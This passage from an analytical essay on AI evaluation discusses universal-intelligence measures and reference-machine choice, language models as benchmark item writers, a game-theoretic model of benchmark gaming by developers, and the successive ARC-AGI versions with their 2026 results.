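Legg and Veness approximated universal intelligence more directly. They wrote random programs in BF, a tiny programming language with eight commands, plus one they added for random numbers. Each program received the agent's actions and returned rewards and observations. Short programs come up more often when symbols are picked at random, so a plain average over the sample already gives them more weight, and Legg and Veness didn't need to calculate $K$. One bit at the start of each program determined whether all the rewards were reversed, which gives an agent that acts at random an expected score of zero.

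Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, from one that acted at random to MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. Most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs in each test. When each trial lasted 100,000 steps, the agents finished in the expected order, with MC-AIXI first. In shorter trials MC-AIXI did worse because it learned slowly. The results were similar when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols or swapped the order of the observation and the reward. This is some evidence that the test is sensible, but all six agents were simple by today's standards, and nobody compared their scores with their performance on tasks that people care about.

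The sample was less trivial than one might infer from the 95% figure. Almost 40% of its programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. Once programs reached 30 symbols, Legg and Veness found many of the environments incomprehensible.

But the sample was far from covering every task. Legg and Veness discarded any program that took more than 1,000 computing steps to respond. This removed only about one program in ten, but it excludes anything that needs a lot of computation, such as a program that could judge a letter of condolence. Familiar tasks are also extremely improbable. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that noughts and crosses takes about 40 rules even in a language designed for describing games. Suppose it takes 100 symbols in BF, and the computer picks each one from ten equally likely symbols. A particular program for the game then has a probability of $10^{-100}$.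 Even if a billion billion programs produced the game, 10,000 samples would almost certainly contain none of them. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the same point about the exact definition. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but they barely affect an agent's score.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe do not expect a random generator to produce the game of draughts, and don't think it has to. Intelligence tests for people also infer ability from artificial puzzles, without sampling the situations in which people use that ability. This is a reasonable defence, but it gives up the claim that the generator covers every task. It relies on success at small, strange puzzles carrying over to other tasks, and the amended premise 3 requires separate evidence for that.

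### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language. In the theory, the language is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The one chosen to measure $K$ is called the reference machine. Switching to another machine changes $K$ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two.

This constant matters little for the complexity of a very long text, but much more in universal intelligence, because the weights are powers of two. A difference of 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text, can change a task's weight by a factor of $2^{20}$, or about a million. If chess took 30 bits on one machine and 10 bits on another with board games built in, its weight would rise from about one in a billion to about one in a thousand.

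Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how bad the choice of universal machine can be. In one of their examples, an agent's first action determines whether it gets full reward forever or none. A machine can give this environment 99.9% of the weight and still be universal, because every other environment keeps a thousandth of its former weight, a loss of only ten bits. Agents that start with the right action then score above 0.999 and all others score below 0.001, regardless of how they would do in other environments.

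They proved that an AIXI built for one reference machine can score close to zero on another where the best possible score is close to 1. They also proved that for any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores close to the highest possible score. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) describes his similar result from 2009. For any single environment, there is a reference machine on which that environment almost completely determines every agent's score.

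These proofs show that bad machines exist, but they don't show that ordinary machines produce different rankings. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings can change with the machine, but they expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. The experiment with BF fits this expectation, though Legg and Veness call it only one data point. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI has less difficulty with bad machines if it explores more. Exploring more improves the agent, but it doesn't make the weights in the test any less arbitrary.

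Attempts to single out a natural machine have not succeeded. Leike and Hutter object that requiring the machine to be easy to translate to and from a standard one only moves the choice to the standard machine. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, propose a symmetry condition under which an environment and its mirror image, where rewards become punishments, should be equally complex. Agents that ignore rewards then score zero, which seems right. But their proof shows how to make any machine symmetric by adding a keyword to its programs, so a machine that strongly favours chess could meet the condition by favouring reversed chess as well. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) compares the problem to asking which properties make a programming language desirable in itself, and finds such properties elusive.

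Alexander and Hutter also suggest that dependence on the machine could be an advantage, since there are many kinds of intelligence. To measure chess intelligence, a tester could pick a machine on which chess-related environments are easy to program. This is a sensible use of the formula, but the tester then has to decide what to measure, as the designer of an ordinary benchmark does.

Legg and Veness make the most ambitious proposal, a complex reference machine that resembles the real world, so that each challenge is as likely in the test as it is in life. Such a machine would solve the problem of coverage, but building it would require knowing how often each kind of challenge occurs, and nobody knows this for an open-ended domain. Premise 2 therefore still holds in a weaker form. The fixed design of a universal generator need not exclude any task, but it still determines how much each one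 counts.

### Language models as item writers

In principle, a language model can also write any question. It builds a text by repeatedly drawing the next word or part of a word, and every option has at least a tiny probability unless the software excludes the least likely ones. The questions it writes in practice depend on its training and instructions.

The ICLR Blogposts essay warns that simply telling a model to write 100 new questions often produces repetitive ones, though it gives no measurements. It also cites a finding from the programming benchmark UniCode that models did equally well on a problem about a card game and one about how an operating system schedules its work, because both had the same underlying logic. A set of questions can therefore look varied while testing the same thing.

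*BenchBench* gave the models that wrote its questions more structure. For each of four subjects (computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts), a "domain card" summarised the topics, terms and constraints of an existing benchmark. Six language models wrote questions from the cards to fill set quotas, and two more wrote questions for one of the test's nine versions. Automatic checks and a model judging quality removed 1,776 of the 16,669 questions, about 11%, because they were ambiguous, had a wrong answer key or broke the rules.

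| Writer | Share of questions removed | Average discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3.5% | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 14.1% | 0.189 |

A question's discrimination here is the correlation between getting it right and doing well on the other questions. Writers with more faulty questions tended to write questions that discriminated less (a correlation of −0.62). *BenchBench* infers that many sets of questions look hard because they are faulty. Six writers are too few to establish this, and without GPT-5-mini the correlation in the table weakens to about −0.15. The writers are also models from 2025, and today's best models may make fewer mistakes.

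The share of faulty questions also varied by subject, from 6.5% for medical questions without images to 15.8% for Chinese questions about other people's thoughts. In mathematics, the share rose from 7.3% to 12.0% when the instructions prompted the models to refer to images. All these figures rely mainly on automatic checks and other models, so a wrong answer that those models also accept could go undetected.

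If testers know how many faulty questions remain, they can correct for them. The ICLR Blogposts essay suggests estimating how often a model passes questions that are known to be faulty. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the questions is faulty and the model passes a share $q$ of those, its observed score is

$$p_{\text{obs}} = (1 - \varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon q$$

where $p$ is its score on the sound questions. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $q = 0.2$ and an observed score of 72%, $p$ is 77.8%.

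The correction has to use a separate $q$ for each model, because a model related to the writer may make the same mistakes. If 10% of the questions have a wrong answer key, and the related model matches the key on 60% of those questions while an equally good unrelated model matches it on 10%, the related model scores five points higher.

*BenchBench* looked for this kind of favouritism and found effects that were "typically modest in aggregate", with some exceptions. It compared each model's average on questions by writers from its own family with its average on all other questions. This comparison mixes favouritism with difficulty. If family A writes easier questions than family B, A's models will seem to have an advantage and B's a disadvantage, even if neither writer favours its own family. In an average over families, the two differences can cancel out. A more informative test would check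 whether A's models gain more from A's questions than B's models do. Grading could also introduce bias, because about 22% of the answers were too open-ended for automatic scoring and were judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is from the same family as one of the writers.

The domain cards keep the writers on the subject, but they also limit coverage. *BenchBench* acknowledges that each card inherits the gaps and biases of the benchmark it is based on. A model that can write questions about contract law will not do so if its card comes from a set of mathematics problems. Without a card, the range of questions would depend on the model's own tendencies, which nobody chose and which may be narrower.

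### Whether any generator is open-ended

Even a varied set of questions may not be enough for an open-ended domain, in which new kinds of task keep appearing. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended if its output stays both novel and learnable to an observer who watches it and tries to predict what comes next. Let $\ell(t, T)$ be the observer's expected error in predicting item $T$ after seeing the first $t$ items.

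- The output is novel if, for any $t$ and any later item $T$, some still later item has a larger expected error. However much the observer has learned, harder surprises are still to come.
- It is learnable if the expected error for a given item $T$ falls as $t$ grows, so that studying more of the earlier output always helps.

A generator that draws its items independently from a fixed distribution cannot meet this definition. After $t$ items, the observer expects the same error on every future item, so the output is not novel. This applies to a program that writes addition problems and also to the random BF programs, so a generator can have almost universal support without being open-ended. A language model that gets the same prompt every time fails for the same reason. BenchBench's writers did receive requests that depended on earlier output, but only to bring each set closer to a fixed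 mix.

The anytime test comes closer, because its environments grow more complex as the test taker succeeds. They may well become harder to predict, but some will be complex only because they contain long stretches without a pattern, and studying earlier environments would not help with those. Live benchmarks may stay novel and learnable for years, but their novelty comes from events in the world, not from the program that turns those events into questions. Nobody seems to have shown that any existing test generator meets both conditions by itself.

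A generator that met these conditions could still have poor coverage. An endless series of new board games, each building on the last, might remain novel and learnable forever without including other kinds of task, such as writing a letter of condolence. Novelty also depends on the observer. A series that keeps surprising a beginner may soon become predictable to an expert, so the test's designer has to decide whose surprise should count.

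## Changing the design of a test as its gaps are found

A generator does not have to cover everything from the start if people can rewrite it when they notice a gap. Running the addition program with a new seed draws new sums from the same set of possible questions, with the same probabilities. Adding a template for subtraction changes both the set and the probabilities. When LiveBench's maintainers replaced old questions each month, they mostly drew new ones from the same set and distribution. They changed both when they added a seventh category.

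Premise 1 of the relocation argument concerns procedures fixed in advance. It applies to each version of a redesigned test but not to the series of versions, because nobody has written down what the later ones will contain. Whether the series comes closer to covering the target domain depends on how its designers find the gaps.

### Rewarding skills the evaluator has no tasks for

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, describe benchmarking as a game between an evaluator and a developer. $F$ is the set of all tasks that matter to society, and $\mu(f)$ is the importance of task $f$, for instance how often people need it done. If a model $\theta$ scores $f(\theta)$ on task $f$, its value to society is

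$$u(\theta) = \sum_{f \in F} \mu(f)\, f(\theta)$$

The evaluator wants this value to be high but knows only some of the tasks in $F$. The developer also knows only some of them, possibly including ones the evaluator has never thought of, and cares only about the score. The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks, then the developer trains a model, and finally the model is tested.

A task here can be a single question or a model's average score over a distribution of questions. A published generator therefore counts as a published task, even if all its seeds are secret.

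Suppose programming, translation and legal advice matter equally, but the evaluator has tasks only for the first two. Suppose also that a model's score in each subject is the square root of the share of training effort spent on it, so a quarter of the effort gives 50%. The developer will divide its effort according to which subjects it expects the evaluator to test.

| What the developer expects | Programming | Translation | Legal advice | Average |
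|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and translation only | 71% | 71% | 0% | 47% |
| Legal advice half as likely as each of the others | 67% | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| All three equally likely | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |

If the evaluator publishes its tasks, the developer does nothing to improve the model's legal advice, because legal advice doesn't affect the score. Truong and colleagues prove more generally that for any fixed, published task set, there is some larger set of tasks, with some weighting, for which the developer's best choice is not the best one for society. This is a worst-case result. Publishing the tasks might do little harm if practice in programming also improved legal advice.

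Now suppose the evaluator keeps its tasks private and draws one at random after the developer has finished. The developer has to prepare for what it thinks might come up. If it gives task $f$ the probability $\tilde\pi(f)$, it will choose the model $\theta_M$ with the highest average score under $\tilde\pi$. Truong and colleagues show that society then loses at most

$$\max_\theta u(\theta) - u(\theta_M) \le 4B \cdot TV(\mu, \tilde\pi)$$

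where $B$ is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on one task. $TV$, the total variation distance, is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the middle row of the table it is 0.13. With $B = 1$ the limit is 53 percentage points, while the actual loss is about 2, so the bound is very loose.

The private test helps in this example only because the developer doesn't know that the evaluator has no tasks on legal advice. Secrecy doesn't improve the test's coverage. The model gets better at legal advice, but its score contains no direct evidence of that, and a reader of the leaderboard could not tell it from a model that did equally well on the other two subjects but whose developer had ignored legal advice.

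### What repeated testing reveals

A score from one random task is too noisy for most purposes, so an evaluator will want several tasks per round and many rounds. With each round, the developer sees more of the evaluator's tasks.

Truong and colleagues assume that the developer starts with correct beliefs about what matters, and holds them as firmly as if it had already seen $|F|$ tasks in the right proportions, where $|F|$ is the number of tasks in $F$. After observing $m$ tasks from the test, it gives those observations a weight of $m/(m + |F|)$ and its original beliefs the rest. Its beliefs can then differ from $\mu$ by no more than that weight, which gives

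$$\text{loss} \le 4B\,\frac{m}{m + |F|}$$

With 400 tasks in $F$ and ten tasks per round, the test results carry 20% of the weight after ten rounds and 50% after forty. In the example with three subjects, the developer would see only programming and translation tasks. Its model's score on legal advice would fall from 58% to 17% after six observed tasks, three from each of those two subjects, and to 5% after 24.

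The formula soon becomes useless as a guarantee, because no loss can be larger than $B$ and the bound exceeds $B$ once $m$ is more than a third of $|F|$. With 400 tasks, that happens at 134 observations. A tighter proof would replace the 4 with a 2 and move that point to 400 observations. The result explains how a private test can lose its good effect, but it doesn't predict how much of that effect the test will lose.

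Fresh items do not slow this process if they come from the same distribution. They give the developer more examples to learn it from. The evaluator can respond by changing the distribution. In the model, it finds one gap before each round and moves a share $\rho$ of the test's probability to tasks near that gap:

$$\pi_t = (1 - \rho)\,\pi_{t-1} + \rho\, g_t$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the test's distribution in round $t$ and $g_t$ is a cluster of tasks around the newly found gap. With $\rho = 0.1$, the original design makes up 35% of the test after ten rounds and 12% after twenty. A developer who learns the new distribution learns something closer to what matters. The developer's old observations also go out of date, so if the evaluator uses $k$ tasks per round, the developer never has more than the equivalent of $k/\rho$ useful observations.

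Truong and colleagues conclude that correction restores the incentive in the long run. But their proof leaves a remainder that does not disappear over time, because each correction adds a cluster that is itself unrepresentative. In one of their simulated runs, this remainder was about 0.4, which is a weak guarantee when scores range from 0 to 1, although the losses in their simulations were much smaller.

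### How many tasks to use in each round

More tasks per round make the score more precise but teach the developer more about the test. Truong and colleagues add up the two costs as

$$L(k) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k}{\rho|F| + k}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks. If $\rho|F|$ is larger than $\sigma^2$, the total is smallest at

$$k^* = \frac{\sigma\rho|F|}{\sqrt{\rho|F|} - \sigma}$$

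For $\sigma = 0.2$, $\rho = 0.1$ and $|F| = 400$, the product $\rho|F|$ is 40, and

$$k^* = \frac{0.2 \times 40}{6.32 - 0.2} \approx 1.3$$

| Tasks per round | Cost of noise | Cost of leakage | Total | Standard deviation of the score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.024 | 0.064 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.048 | 0.068 | 14 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.200 | 0.204 | 6 |
| 40 | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 3 |

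The formula leads to a leaderboard on which scores move by 20 points from luck alone, which few people would accept. This happens because it adds two different kinds of quantity. The first term is a squared error, so 20 points count as only 0.04, while the second comes from a worst-case limit on lost performance. An evaluator who needs precision would give the first term more weight and choose a larger $k$. One task can also be a whole set of questions, so "one task per round" may mean thousands of questions on a single subject.

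Truong and colleagues present the formula as a heuristic and compare it with simulations. For $\rho = 0.01$ it gave about 10 tasks, while the simulated optimum was 3. For $\rho = 0.1$ it gave about 12, while the optimum was 34, though the quantity being minimized barely changed over a wide range. Both comparisons set $\sigma$ to $\sqrt{2}$, but the standard deviation of scores between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.5. The more useful result is the direction of the effect, which is that an evaluator who repairs gaps faster can reveal more of the test.

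Truong and colleagues based their main simulation on the results of 48 models on the 13,542 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. A statistical model explained the differences in these results by eight skills. They then took a pool of 400 tasks, each needing some mixture of the skills. The evaluator knew four of the skills, which left it with 90 tasks. The developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight skills.

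In a single round, society got a poor result when the evaluator published its tasks, whether few or many. When the task was private and random, a developer who knew all eight skills and had enough tasks to practise on came close to the best possible result. Over 200 rounds without correction, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator used more tasks per round. When the evaluator corrected 10% or 20% of the distribution each round, the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and correcting slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many real benchmarks work by default.

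The experiment did not involve training a model. It took its mixtures of skills from MMLU-Pro and simulated a developer who followed the theory's rules, so it checks the mathematics more than it tests how companies behave. It also assumes that improving one skill always takes away from another. When skills support each other, as they sometimes did in the Reasoning Gym experiments, untested skills will suffer less if a developer trains only for the test.

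### Where knowledge of the gaps comes from

The theory needs $F$ to be finite, so for an open-ended domain there is no value of $|F|$ to put in the formula. If $|F|$ grows without limit, $m/(m + |F|)$ shrinks to zero, which would imply that a developer could observe a test of an open-ended domain forever and learn nothing about it. This odd result arises because the developer's starting beliefs count for as much as $|F|$ observations.

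The more important assumption is that the evaluator discovers a missing task with a probability proportional to $\mu(f) - \pi(f)$, the amount by which the test underrepresents it. In the example, legal advice is the only underrepresented subject, so the evaluator finds it in the first round.

Truong and colleagues justify this with a simple model of complaints, which assumes that users meet all tasks equally often and are more likely to complain the worse the tested model does. But an evaluator with access to users like these has a random sample of the tasks that matter, and could draw the test from it. Real complaints are a much poorer sample. Someone who receives confident but wrong legal advice may never notice, and people whose language a model handles badly may stop using it without telling anyone.

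They mention other ways to find gaps, such as audits that check for missing languages or types of reasoning. An auditor needs a list of what to check for, and that list can have the same gaps as the test. Evaluators can also compare how models rank on different subsets of a test, but only with tasks they already have. The theory shows what an evaluator could achieve by knowing about the gaps, but the evaluator has to get that knowledge from outside the test.

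Repairs are also slow. According to Truong and colleagues, HELM, a large collection of language-model benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC Prize Foundation has so far released two redesigned successors to Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI.

| | Version 1 (2019) | Version 2 (2025) | Version 3 (2026) |
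|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Pairs of coloured grids | Pairs of coloured grids | Small games without instructions |
| Task | Find the rule and apply it to a new grid | The same, often with several rules in sequence | Explore, work out the goal and reach it |
| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Score | Share of puzzles solved | Share of puzzles solved | Number of actions, compared with people |

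The foundation had kept the puzzles for official scoring private, but it came to believe that models were still overfitting the first two versions. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, explain that this can happen when the public and private puzzles are too similar and a model has trained on a lot of public material. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one method, in which a developer has a model write new puzzles of the same type, solve them and check the solutions, and then trains on the successful reasoning. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles.

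Their evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of plain numbers, wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC-AGI assigns those colours to those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. The model had clearly met the format before. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much this familiarity raised its scores. This is the kind of leak Truong and colleagues describe, in which the items stay secret but the developer learns their distribution.

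Version 3 reveals less of its test. Only 25 of its 135 games are public. Another 55 are for testing models through companies' servers, and the other 55 are for a competition in which the foundation controls the games more tightly. An in-house studio made all the games by hand, partly for the reasons Chollet gave in 2019. The hidden games are harder than the public ones, and most work differently, so practising on the public games teaches a developer little about the rest.

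This seems to have worked, at least for a while. Researchers at Duke University wrote software to help Claude Opus 4.6 play, which raised its score on one public game from 0% to 97.1% but left its score on another at 0%. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported almost perfect results on the public games in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, when the best verified score on the hidden games was 7.78%. They had built software for the task, and the hidden-set score came from a model without it, so the gap has more than one cause. ARC Prize (2026) also mentions a prize-winning entrant who found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the leaderboard.

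Scores on the hidden games then rose very quickly. In May they were still below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Provider's own set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
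| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official set-up was holding its model back. In that set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes after each move. OpenAI's own set-up also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With these two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Some of the low scores in spring therefore probably reflected poor memory between moves rather than an inability to work out the games.

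GPT-6 Astra also played efficiently, needing fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in OpenAI's set-up. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that the model is an artificial general intelligence. It notes that version 3 has a narrow format, with fixed rules and goals, and "does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world". ARC Prize does not report whether OpenAI had trained the model on similar games, which would affect how well the result predicts performance on unfamiliar tasks.

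### Wider, or only harder

Version 2 mainly made the test harder again. Its puzzles take people ten times as long, and some require a player to work out what a symbol stands for, but a player still looks at example grids and fills in a new one.

Version 3 widened the range of tasks by using games in which the player has to find out what a button does or what counts as winning, which no grid puzzle can require. The games contain no language, numbers or cultural symbols, and a game qualifies only if at least two out of ten untrained people can finish it, usually within about 20 minutes. These rules make the comparison with people fair but exclude most of what people do at work.

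The drop in scores is weak evidence that the redesign widened what the test covers. Models that did well on version 2 scored below 1% on version 3. This could be because the games require a new ability, because they are harder, or because the set-up prevented models from using abilities they had. OpenAI's result suggests that the set-up was part of the reason. Changes to the scoring also make versions harder to compare, as changes to the questions between rounds do in live benchmarks. Judging whether a redesign adds a new kind of task requires looking at the tasks themselves.

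The foundation also looks for gaps differently from the evaluator in the theory, which finds missing tasks according to their importance. The foundation wants tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", so the failures of current models guide each redesign. As in adversarial collection, this can leave out skills that current models have but later ones may lack. Retiring old versions adds to this risk. The competition on version 2 ended in 2026, after four teams passed 85% on its private puzzles. A series covers more over time only if people keep running the older tests alongside the new ones.

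In December 2024, Chollet proposed using the series itself as the measure, writing that artificial general intelligence will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This avoids having to list every task or decide how much each one counts. But people may fail to find such a task because they didn't look in the right place. The criterion also leaves out tasks that most people find hard, such as designing a drug.

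A perfect score on one version of the games does not guarantee competent office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, not even GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% on version 3. The tasks came from one organisation, so they don't show how the models would do in other jobs.

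The foundation is developing version 4 for release in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will require players to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. This would again add something the earlier versions lacked. The designers will have to decide how to recognise and score new ideas, and any that their method cannot recognise will not count.
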